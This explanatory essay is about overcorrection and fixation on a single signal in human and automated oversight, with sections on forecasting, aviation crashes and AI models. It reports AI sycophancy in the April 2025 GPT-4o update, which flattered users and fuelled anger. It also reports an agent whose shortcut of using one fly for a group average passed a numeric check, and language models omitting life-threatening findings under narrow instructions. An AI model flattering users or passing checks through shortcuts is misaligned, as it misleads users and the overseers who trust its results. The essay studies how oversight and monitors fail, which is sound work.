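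Suppose two indicators measure the boiler's temperature. Both are right on average and their errors are independent, but the flashing one has an error variance of 4 and the dull one has an error variance of 1. An overseer who uses only the flashing one has an estimate with a variance of 4. The best combination weights each indicator by the inverse of its error variance:

estimate = 0.2 × flashing indicator + 0.8 × dull indicator

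variance = 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8

Looking only at the flashing indicator therefore gives a variance of 4, five times the 0.8 that the best weighting of the two would give. Even a plain average would be much better, with a variance of 1.25. The flashing indicator is still useful, because the dull one alone would give a variance of 1.

If the boiler has no other disturbances and the overseer corrects the whole deviation she reads each time, the true temperature will be off by exactly the error in her last reading. The variance of the temperature will be 4 if she uses the flashing indicator and 0.8 if she combines the two.

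A poor signal also calls for a smaller correction. Suppose the boiler's true temperature normally varies around its target with a variance of 1, and the flashing indicator reads 5 degrees too high. Most of that is probably measurement error. If both the temperature and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of the true excess is:

5 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1 degree

If an overseer sees one indicator read 5 degrees too high and cools the boiler by 5 degrees, she will leave it 4 degrees too cold on average. If the best combination of the two indicators had read 5 degrees too high instead, the best estimate would have been that the boiler was 5 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.8, degrees too hot. An overseer who ignores the second indicator should therefore correct less than one who uses both, but a flashing light encourages her to correct more.

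All this assumes that the indicators' errors are independent, which was not true of most of the position checks on the Royal Majesty.

### Side effects: one control, two variables

An overseer can read a boiler's temperature without noise or delay and still correct it too much. Suppose the temperature is slightly too high, at 2 units above its target, and the water level is also slightly too high, at 1 unit above. The units are scaled so that one unit of either error is equally serious. She cools the boiler by adding cold feedwater, and each turn of the valve lowers the temperature by 1 and raises the level by 1.

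| Turns of the valve | Temperature error | Level error | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

If she watches only the temperature, two turns look perfect because they bring the error on her gauge to zero. But they leave the boiler as a whole worse off than if she had left it alone. Half a turn would have been best, so she has corrected four times as much as she should have.

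Even the best use of this valve barely helps. If she watched both gauges, she would probably look for another control, such as the fuel, that lowers the temperature without raising the water level. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly cut the water injection to control one water level, which helped to uncover the core.

Side effects are harder to discover than noise. An overseer who over-corrects for noise can see the one signal she watches swing back and forth, but when her correction has side effects, that signal improves every time. If she judges the correction by that signal, she will conclude that it worked and repeat it.

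### The opposite error

Correcting as little as possible is also risky, because some errors are real and will not go away on their own. *The Funnel Experiment* describes two mistakes, which Shraim traces to the statistician Walter Shewhart. One is to treat chance variation as a real change, and the other is to treat a real change as chance. Shraim points out that reducing one tends to increase the other.

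The gain shows how large the cost can be. Suppose a process has ordinary noise of variance V, and every so often its level shifts permanently by five times the standard deviation of the noise, up or down at random. With no extra delay, the long-run average squared error is:

| How often the level shifts | Gain of 0.1 | Gain of 0.4 | Gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 readings | 1.18V | 1.29V | 2.03V |
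| Every 100 readings | 2.37V | 1.64V | 2.25V |

If shifts are rare, the cautious overseer with a gain of 0.1 does best of the three. If they happen every 100 readings, she does slightly worse than someone who corrects every error in full, because more than a third of each shift remains after ten corrections. An overseer who never corrects would do worst in the long run, because the shifts would accumulate.

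The best gain therefore depends on how often the system really changes, which an overseer of a new or rarely faulty system may not know. She could also act only on errors above some threshold, but a threshold high enough to exclude most flukes will also delay her response to small real faults.

Average squared error also gives equal weight to having too much water in a boiler and having too little. If a dry boiler would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary top-up, the operator should top it up whenever the gauge reads low, even if only one low reading in 20 is correct.

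## Do people who oversee algorithms and AI models steer by one signal?

Overseers sometimes seem to rely on one signal, but most of the evidence is about their decisions rather than their attention. Managers have adjusted sales forecasts too far, people have stopped using an accurate algorithm after seeing its mistakes, and OpenAI released a flattering chatbot because users seemed to like it. These cases fit fixation on one signal, but nobody tracked these people's eyes or counted which signals they read. The nearest thing to evidence about attention comes from researchers who observed forecasters and a laboratory scientist at work.

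Gaube and colleagues distinguish between correcting single outputs as they appear and watching a system's overall behaviour to redesign or retrain it. Most of the research is about single outputs.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

Companies with many products often use software to forecast demand for each one. Managers then change some of the forecasts, for example because they know a promotion is coming. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the outcomes. In three of the companies, the managers' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

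*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reported how often managers went too far. Three of the four companies were manufacturers and the other was a retailer.

| Change to the forecast | Wrong direction | Right direction, too far | Right direction, not far enough | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 34% | 32% | 34% | 29%, then 40% |
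| Manufacturers, lowered | 28% | 25% | 47% | 47%, then 27% |
| Retailer, raised | 51% | 32% | 17% | 32%, then 65% |
| Retailer, lowered | 21% | 33% | 46% | 41%, then 29% |

The retailer's managers did worst when they raised a forecast. They left it too high 83% of the time and doubled the average error. Using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have given an average error of 28%.

A change that goes too far can still help, as long as it is less than twice as large as it should have been. At the manufacturers, at least half of the increases that overshot still improved the forecast, but at the retailer most made it worse.

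Small changes probably did harm because managers made them when they had weak evidence. At the manufacturers, the smaller half of the increases went in the right direction 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger half. At the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%. But small mistakes also added little error. When Fildes and colleagues tested the forecasts without the smaller half of all changes, the average error rose in three of the four groups and barely moved in the fourth.

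#### Which signal did the managers use?

The researchers observed forecasting at all four companies. Managers seemed to pay most attention to the latest movement in sales, and they often treated the change between the last two periods as the trend. This looks like steering by one salient signal, and it resembles moving the funnel after every marble in Deming's funnel experiment.

However, the managers' changes to the forecasts helped most when they followed the latest movement in sales. These changes cut the median error by 6 percentage points after a rise and by 12 after a fall, while changes in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the event that prompted the change, such as a promotion, had already started to affect sales. The latest movement was therefore a fairly good signal, and it does not explain why the managers raised forecasts too far.

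Incentives may explain more of that. An overseer may deliberately aim high because empty shelves are costly, without having misread anything. One manufacturer preferred its forecasts to be too high. The retailer's staff often entered how much they wanted to stock instead of how much they expected to sell, which probably accounts for much of the bias in their figures.

Laboratory experiments provide clearer evidence of needless correction. According to Fildes and colleagues, people in these experiments often changed forecasts without any extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random noise. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept changing forecasts even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

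### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

An overseer can also overcorrect by rejecting a system altogether. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied this in *Algorithm Aversion* by letting people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In their first experiment, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. Some first went through 15 practice cases and saw how accurate the model was, how accurate they were themselves, or both, while a control group had no practice cases. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

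People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in three more experiments, including one in which the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts. In two of the experiments, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their average error was nearly twice the model's.

Across all the experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results, although in one of the four comparisons the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

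Seeing the model's mistakes consistently lowered people's confidence in it. Seeing a human forecaster's larger mistakes lowered confidence in that forecaster in only one of the four experiments. The experiments do not establish why. The model's individual misses may have stood out more than its better overall record, or people may have taken in the whole record and been disappointed that it was not close to perfect.

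The design also made the reaction look more drastic. People in the first experiment had to use one forecaster for all ten students, so someone who lost a little confidence in the model could show it only by abandoning the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

#### Conspicuous mistakes

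More recent experiments vary something close to the salience of a mistake. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, compared blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise can confidently recognise, with equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot. The blatant mistakes caused more aversion, both to a predictive model and to a large language model doing a reasoning task. One of the four experiments directly replicated an influential earlier study and suggested that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too.

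People avoided a human adviser in much the same way after a blatant mistake, so the effect looks more like a general response to conspicuous errors than a prejudice against machines. It may not be a failure of attention, because people can't react to a subtle mistake they don't recognise, and an adviser who gets an easy question wrong may deserve less trust than one who gets a hard question wrong by the same amount.

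*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) also found no general prejudice against algorithms. In a preregistered online experiment, people were told that answers to five economics questions came from either human economists or AI chatbots, then judged whether the answers were correct. They did not systematically favour the economists. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because these people had not first watched a chatbot make mistakes.

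### Child-welfare workers who resisted a wrong score

When somebody reports possible child neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker often has to decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county started showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from administrative records. If the score for the child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the software marked the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

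The software had a fault that made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the software should have shown. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases with underestimated scores for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. The workers seem to have chosen well, because social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the cases they investigated that had underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated.

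Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly discounted them only in the top band. When the software marked a case as mandatory to investigate, workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time, and 57% of the time when the mark was a mistake. Some of the wrongly marked cases may have deserved investigation anyway, since a child whose correct score was 17 would also count as wrongly marked.

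Before the software arrived, workers investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they weren't simply ignoring it. Yet the later rate for these high-risk cases was about the same however low the displayed score was, even when the software had understated the risk of removal by more than 12 points. If the displayed score caused the increase, it is odd that a much lower score made no difference. The software may have changed how workers read the records, or the cases with the worst underestimates may also have come with more alarming phone calls, but we can't tell from a study of past decisions.

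De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and look up the correct records themselves. The workers had also learned to do the job without a score, so people hired later might rely on it more. The study is good evidence that a conspicuous number doesn't always determine people's decisions, but it did not record which information the workers read. It also measured errors against the score the software should have shown, not against the true risk to the child.

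### When the measure becomes the goal

When people steer a whole system by a metric, their steering can also make the metric misleading. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, often stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a chatbot's approval rating equals its usefulness plus its flattery, while its real value to users equals its usefulness minus its flattery. If all past versions flattered equally, those with higher ratings were better by the difference in ratings. The developers then train the chatbot to raise its rating. If flattery is twice as easy to add as usefulness, the work that would have added 5 units of usefulness can add 10 units of flattery instead. The rating then rises by 10 while the real value falls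 by 10, and an overseer who watches only the rating will think this version is the best so far.

A manager might know that a rating is only a measure and still chase it because her pay depends on it. In surrogation, accounting researchers' term for something very close to metric fixation, managers lose sight of the goal itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, found more surrogation among people paid on a single measure of a strategy than among people paid on several. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), they found less of it when people had helped to choose the strategy.

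Using several measures may help because they sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the goal. These experiments inferred surrogation from people's judgments and choices, so they don't show where people's attention went.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

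According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared users given the update with other users, those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy.

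The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague warning from a few people. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over a behaviour problem even if the numbers looked good.

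This is a fairly good example of metric fixation. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But it relied on more than one number, since the offline tests and the A/B test both looked favourable. The problem was closer to the one on the Royal Majesty, where several checks agreed because none could detect the actual error. OpenAI's case is a poor example of attentional tunneling, because the company noticed the testers' warning and decided not to act on it. It also changed its view quickly, and began to reverse the update within three days.

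#### Did OpenAI then over-correct?

Restoring the old version only removed the change that had caused the trouble, so it was not an over-correction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, is a better candidate. OpenAI had deliberately made it less agreeable, and reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in tests designed to provoke them. Many users complained that it was cold. Within days OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, and about a week after the launch it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people found it too formal.

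The sequence looks like an overshoot followed by a correction. Warmth and sycophancy also appear hard to adjust separately. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that training five models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. A company that tries to remove sycophancy could therefore easily remove some wanted warmth as well.

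The other explanation is that users want different things. Suppose half prefer a warmth of 3 out of 10 and the other half prefer 7. A model set at 5 will draw complaints from both groups, even though no single setting would be better on average. After the GPT-5 complaints, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed to let users customise the model's personality, and it later added a choice of styles. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That suggests a small group strongly preferred it, although the figure understates demand because most users had no access to it.

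OpenAI also said that its internal tests found no increase in sycophancy after it made GPT-5 warmer. If so, the company did not simply undo its earlier correction. Both explanations could be partly right, and complaints alone are not enough to tell them apart, because the people who complain are not a random sample of users.

### What people watch when they oversee AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal from a user, makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as code and web browsers. Its overseer has far more to read than a single score. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. With this much to read, overseers often have to rely on a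 few signals.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did ordinary research tasks. The team set the agents tasks and examined the outputs, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching continuously.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then combine the averages. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin of error, so anyone who checked only the final numbers would have passed it. When the team reviewed the procedure, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average.

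The answer was the most conspicuous signal and it was misleading, but the team looked further, so this is an example of people avoiding fixation. It also shows how a single measure can fail even when accurate, because the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer if the chosen fly had been unusually fast.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, used a simple plot as a quick check on another task. The agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. The plot had one line for the position of each front leg. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the lines did not, something had already gone wrong.

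This quick check catches some serious errors but can miss others. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs, and the lines on the plot can still alternate as they should. If each stride lasted 20 frames, the shift would mislabel two of them, one when the leg lifts and one when it lands, so a tenth of the labels would be wrong.

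Ryo knew about this error and treated the plot as a first check, so he was not fixating on it. A less experienced overseer might stop at the plot. Passi and Singh describe what one expert chose to look at and why, but did not measure how long he looked or how many errors he missed. A laboratory that looks for agents' failures is also a favourable setting for careful oversight, because people there expect mistakes and have time to investigate. Someone using an agent to finish ordinary work faster has less reason to open the log when the answer looks right.

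## Can an automated monitor depend too heavily on one signal?

An automated monitor is software that watches another system and raises alerts or intervenes, using fixed rules or a learned model. It can depend on one signal as heavily as any person, but for different reasons. Its designers may have connected it to only one sensor, its training may have given nearly all the weight to one feature of the data, or its instructions may limit it to reporting on one thing. Reliance on a single sensor has contributed to fatal crashes. The evidence about training and instructions comes from experiments on neural networks and language models.

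### Rules that use one sensor

#### MCAS and Lion Air Flight 610 (2018)

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and no longer provides enough lift. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, one on each side. Boeing gave the MAX new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to improve its handling at high angles when pilots fly by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

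The aircraft had two flight control computers, and each received the angle from the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, so MCAS used one sensor at a time. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, is the official account of what happened when that sensor was wrong.

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error. The aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. About two minutes into the flight, the left sensor recorded 18 degrees nose-up while the right recorded 3 degrees nose-down.

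Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The faulty reading stayed high, so the cycle repeated. KNKT's log lists 25 activations in the last six and a half minutes of the flight, and the pilots trimmed the nose back up after every one except the last.

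For more than five minutes, the captain kept the stabilizer between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. In less than 50 seconds, four automatic commands lowered the setting by 5.7 units and the first officer raised it by only 0.6, which left it at 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and everyone on board died.

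Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim, so the software started afresh after each correction and kept no running total of its own commands. This did little harm while the captain reversed nearly all of each command, but the commands added up once the first officer reversed only part of them. Players in the beer game similarly gave too little weight to orders they had already placed.

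On other 737s, pulling back on the column stops the stabilizer from pushing the nose down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing also disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

The right-hand sensor could have exposed the fault. An "AOA DISAGREE" message was supposed to appear when the two sensors' readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. However, a software error limited the message to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which only about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017, but concluded that the missing message did not affect safety and planned to fix the error in 2020.

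The pilots did get many other warnings. The faulty sensor also fed the stall warning, which shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and it distorted the airspeed and altitude on his display. Several alarms therefore shared one source, as the reassuring checks on the Royal Majesty had, and most of them suggested a problem somewhere other than the stabilizer. The crew spent much of the flight looking for and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

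KNKT listed nine contributing factors. One was that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Another, which Aviation Safety Network reproduces, was that the crew could not effectively manage the multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and distracting radio calls. The pilots' flight manual and training also did not mention MCAS.

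A different crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before, with the same fault. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told them that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, and they flew the rest of the way using the manual trim wheel. They had not diagnosed the sensor fault, but they noticed what the automation was doing and stopped it. Their maintenance report mentioned the airspeed and altitude alerts but not the stabilizer, so the next crew had to work out the problem themselves.

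The word "fixated" does not quite fit MCAS, because the system never received the right-hand sensor's reading and so could not use it to correct its response. Boeing's designers could have included that second signal.

#### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 (2009)

Nearly ten years earlier, an older model of 737 had crashed after a different device, the autothrottle, relied on a bad reading from one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters. An autothrottle controls engine thrust, and a radio altimeter measures height above the ground. The official report is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

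During the approach to Amsterdam, the left-hand altimeter read −8 feet. The altimeter system classed this reading as valid and passed it to the autothrottle. When the aircraft began its descent to the runway from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle went into a mode that normally starts below 27 feet, just before touchdown, and cut the thrust to idle. The autopilot, which was using the correct reading from the right-hand altimeter, kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed fell. Dekker (2009), in his *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* for the Board, described one part of the automation as landing while the other was flying.

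A timeline in AeroSafety World (2010) shows how little time the crew had. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet, and the stall warning came 24 seconds later, at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls, which probably interrupted him. The autothrottle, still on, pulled the throttles back to idle. Nine seconds after the warning, the crew applied full thrust, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

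Dekker explains why the crew might have found the idle thrust unremarkable. Air traffic control had brought them in above the normal descent path, so they needed to lose height and speed together. For 70 seconds, the aircraft descended and slowed as they wanted. After that, the clue was that it had not stopped slowing down, and people find it hard to notice when something fails to happen. The crew knew that the left altimeter was behaving oddly, but they were using the right-hand autopilot, and Boeing's manuals and training gave them reason to think this protected them.

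The two reports differ on whether the autothrottle had a backup. The Board says it would have used the right altimeter if the left one had detected an error in itself. Dekker says it always used the left one and, on models made before 2005, did not compare the two. On either account, nothing checked one altimeter against the other. The only protection was the left altimeter's test of its own height reading, which accepted a reading of −8 feet when the aircraft was still about 2,000 feet up.

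The reports also differ on how much to blame the crew. The Board found that the crew had failed to monitor the speed and had not carried out the stall recovery properly, and that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished the landing checklist. Dekker found no persuasive evidence of a rushed approach. He objected to advising pilots to mistrust the machine and watch it more closely, because a single failure could still have the same effect. The NZ Herald later reported that the Board had left out or played down criticisms of Boeing after objections from an American team that included Boeing and federal officials.

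Both reports seem partly right. The pilots' displays showed the low speed for 24 seconds, and the airspeed indicator eventually began to flash. Even if the pilots had caught it, the autothrottle would still have depended on one altimeter on the next flight.

### What training can leave out

A learned monitor may receive every signal yet barely use most of them. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. One cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before, and sometimes instead of, complicated ones. Gradient starvation may explain part of this bias.

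Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature counts, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. When a model sorts cases into two classes, a common choice is the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

The margin is how strongly the model's score favours the correct answer. It is zero if the model is undecided and negative if the model favours the wrong answer. The pull that one training example exerts on the weights is:

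pull = 1 ÷ (1 + e^margin)

An example's pull on the model's weights is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If one strong feature quickly brings the margin to 4, the pull on the weights of all the other features in that example becomes 28 times weaker, because the model already has the right answer and training has little left to correct.

#### A boiler monitor that barely uses the pressure

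Suppose engineers train a simple model to detect overheating from temperature and pressure. In their records the two signals always agree, but the temperature signal is three times as strong. The model's weight on each signal starts at zero and grows in proportion to the signal's strength, so the temperature weight is always three times as large. Each signal contributes its weight times its strength to the margin, so temperature contributes nine times as much as pressure. When the margin reaches 4, temperature supplies 3.6 of it and pressure 0.4. If the engineers had trained the model to the same margin on pressure alone, pressure would have supplied all 4.

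Now the thermometer fails and shows overheating while the pressure is normal. The score favours overheating by 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, which corresponds to a probability of 96%. The probability would have been 98% if the pressure had also indicated overheating, so the contrary evidence hardly changes the answer.

More training on the same records would leave the contributions at nine to one, and raising the margin from 4 to 8 would take about 50 times as long as reaching 4 did. In a model this simple, the engineers could rescale the two readings to be equally strong. This is harder in a deep network, which builds its own features from the raw data.

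A human overseer who neglects the pressure gauge may not have looked at it, in which case an alarm could draw her attention to it. The model, however, receives the pressure reading every time and gives it little weight, so making the gauge more conspicuous would have no effect.

#### Evidence from small experiments

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect in a small network trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could separate them, and the network achieved almost no loss using the horizontal position alone.

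The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The researchers brightened every photograph of a dog and darkened every photograph of a cat, trained a standard network on them, and tested it on unaltered photographs. Brightness predicted the right answer perfectly in training but was of no use in the test. They reported that the most frequent feature had starved all the others.

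Neglecting a feature does not always make a monitor worse. If the thermometer never failed, a monitor that mostly used temperature would work well. Training data can also correct the problem if it includes cases where the strong feature is wrong. In the boiler example, a record of a failed thermometer would have a margin of −3.2 and a pull of 0.96, more than 50 times that of an ordinary record. A modest number of such records would lead the model to use the pressure, but the training data for a monitor of rare faults is likely to contain few of them.

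These experiments used artificial data or altered pictures, with a shortcut that worked every time. Large language models learn from much more varied text, where few features are that dependable, and it is uncertain how much gradient starvation affects them. More recent work on language models has examined their answers, including how a narrow instruction changes what they report.

### What an instruction can leave out

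*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow task makes a model omit a danger it would otherwise report. Shin wrote templates that produced 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the lungs and heart.

Four models mentioned the dangerous finding in about 100% of cases when asked to report all clinically significant findings. When Shin instead asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, the models never mentioned the dangerous finding.

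The developer seemed to matter more than the size of the model. GPT-4o did no better than the much smaller GPT-4o mini. In a further test with 24 of the descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still did so 96% of the time when the instruction forbade any other finding and said that mentioning one would count as a failure. The GPT-5 result is less certain because the model used up its output allowance on many cases, leaving only nine pairs of answers for the work-up instruction.

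#### Counting ribs

Shin also made a version of the radiologists' gorilla test. He added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images and asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. While counting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. Two of the 12 images later turned out not to be X-rays, and two others were duplicates, but leaving these out did not change the direction of any comparison.

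On images with nothing added, GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36% of the time when asked to describe everything and never when asked to count ribs. A broader question can therefore reduce omissions but increase false alarms.

#### How reliable are the results?

The length of the answers may explain part of the effect. When Shin asked one narrow question about the nodule, the models almost never mentioned the dangerous finding, and their answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open instruction. With three questions, answers averaged 1,046 characters and Haiku mentioned the finding 88% of the time, but the OpenAI models still never did. Shin concludes that the effect depends on how broad an answer the model commits to giving, although this does not explain why longer answers helped only some models.

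The length of the answers also affected the measurement, because the two language models that judged whether each answer mentioned the finding read only its first 1,500 characters. In a repeat three weeks later, the judges read the full answers, and the OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice as often as before. The developers may have changed the models in the meantime, but the original figures probably exaggerate the omissions somewhat. Even on the newer figures, the OpenAI models left out a life-threatening finding in about 80% of cases, and they completed the requested work-up in about 90%.

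The study is a preprint by one author, and its cases are synthetic. One of the judging models was also a subject of the study, but removing its judgments moved no result by more than five percentage points. Shin ran the tests in June 2026, when GPT-4o was already an old model. The percentages should not be taken as estimates for current models or real scans. The large gap between narrow and open instructions is more convincing, because each model saw the same description both times.

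#### Did the models just do as they were told?

Shin argues that instructions narrow a model's attention as they do a person's. People miss the gorilla because the experimenter has told them to count passes, and in another study he cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity because they had been asked to rule out melanoma. He therefore does not consider it a rival explanation that the models merely followed instructions, such as a request to work up a nodule.

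This reply is fairly good for the work-up, because a doctor who asks for one would surely want to hear about a tension pneumothorax. It is weaker for the instruction to mention nothing else, because reporting the danger would mean disobeying it. The comparison with people is also loose, since people who miss the gorilla say afterwards that they did not see it, while the models' answers don't show whether they failed to detect the finding or detected it and left it out. Shin claims only that the models failed to report it.

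The difference hardly matters to a patient, but it matters a lot to somebody trying to fix the monitor. A better question can recover something the model left out, but not something the model can't detect.

#### A second model with an open question

Shin tested such a fix on 24 descriptions. GPT-4o mini wrote a report on the nodule and mentioned none of the 24 dangerous findings. He then gave the report and the original description to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted, and Claude restored all 24.

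He also ran the second model on 24 descriptions with no dangerous finding, and it raised a false alert on three of them (12%). One alert flagged the classification of the nodule as wrong, the other two flagged reassuring statements missing from the report, and none described an emergency that didn't exist.

With so few cases, the true recovery rate could be as low as about 86%, and the true false-alert rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. These ranges are optimistic because Shin built the descriptions from a small number of templates. If one scan in 100 had a dangerous finding, a reviewer with the observed rates would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one.

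Asking an open-ended question may have helped more than adding a second model. GPT-4o mini reported nearly all the dangerous findings itself when Shin asked about everything, so a second pass by the same model might have worked almost as well.

### How people and automated monitors compare

Automated monitors avoid some of the human causes of fixation but have weaknesses that people do not. In this table, fixed rules and learned models sometimes differ from each other as much as people differ from software.

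| | People | Automated monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Stress and fatigue | Detection declines over a long watch, and pressure can narrow attention or scatter it | No fatigue or stress, so a wrong rule also operates at full strength for as long as it has power |
| Number of signals watched | Few at once, but a person can go and look at something new | Every connected input, but nothing the designers left out and little that training gave no weight |
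| Consistency | Varies between people and over time | A fixed rule gives the same response to the same inputs, but a language model's report can depend heavily on the wording of the request |
| Speed and size of correction | Slower, and often too large when effects are delayed | Very fast, with a size that depends on the design and no limit on repetition unless the designers set one |
| Noticing something unspecified | Possible but unreliable, as when 4 of 24 radiologists reported the gorilla | Impossible for a simple fixed rule, and anywhere from never to nearly always for language models with a narrow task |
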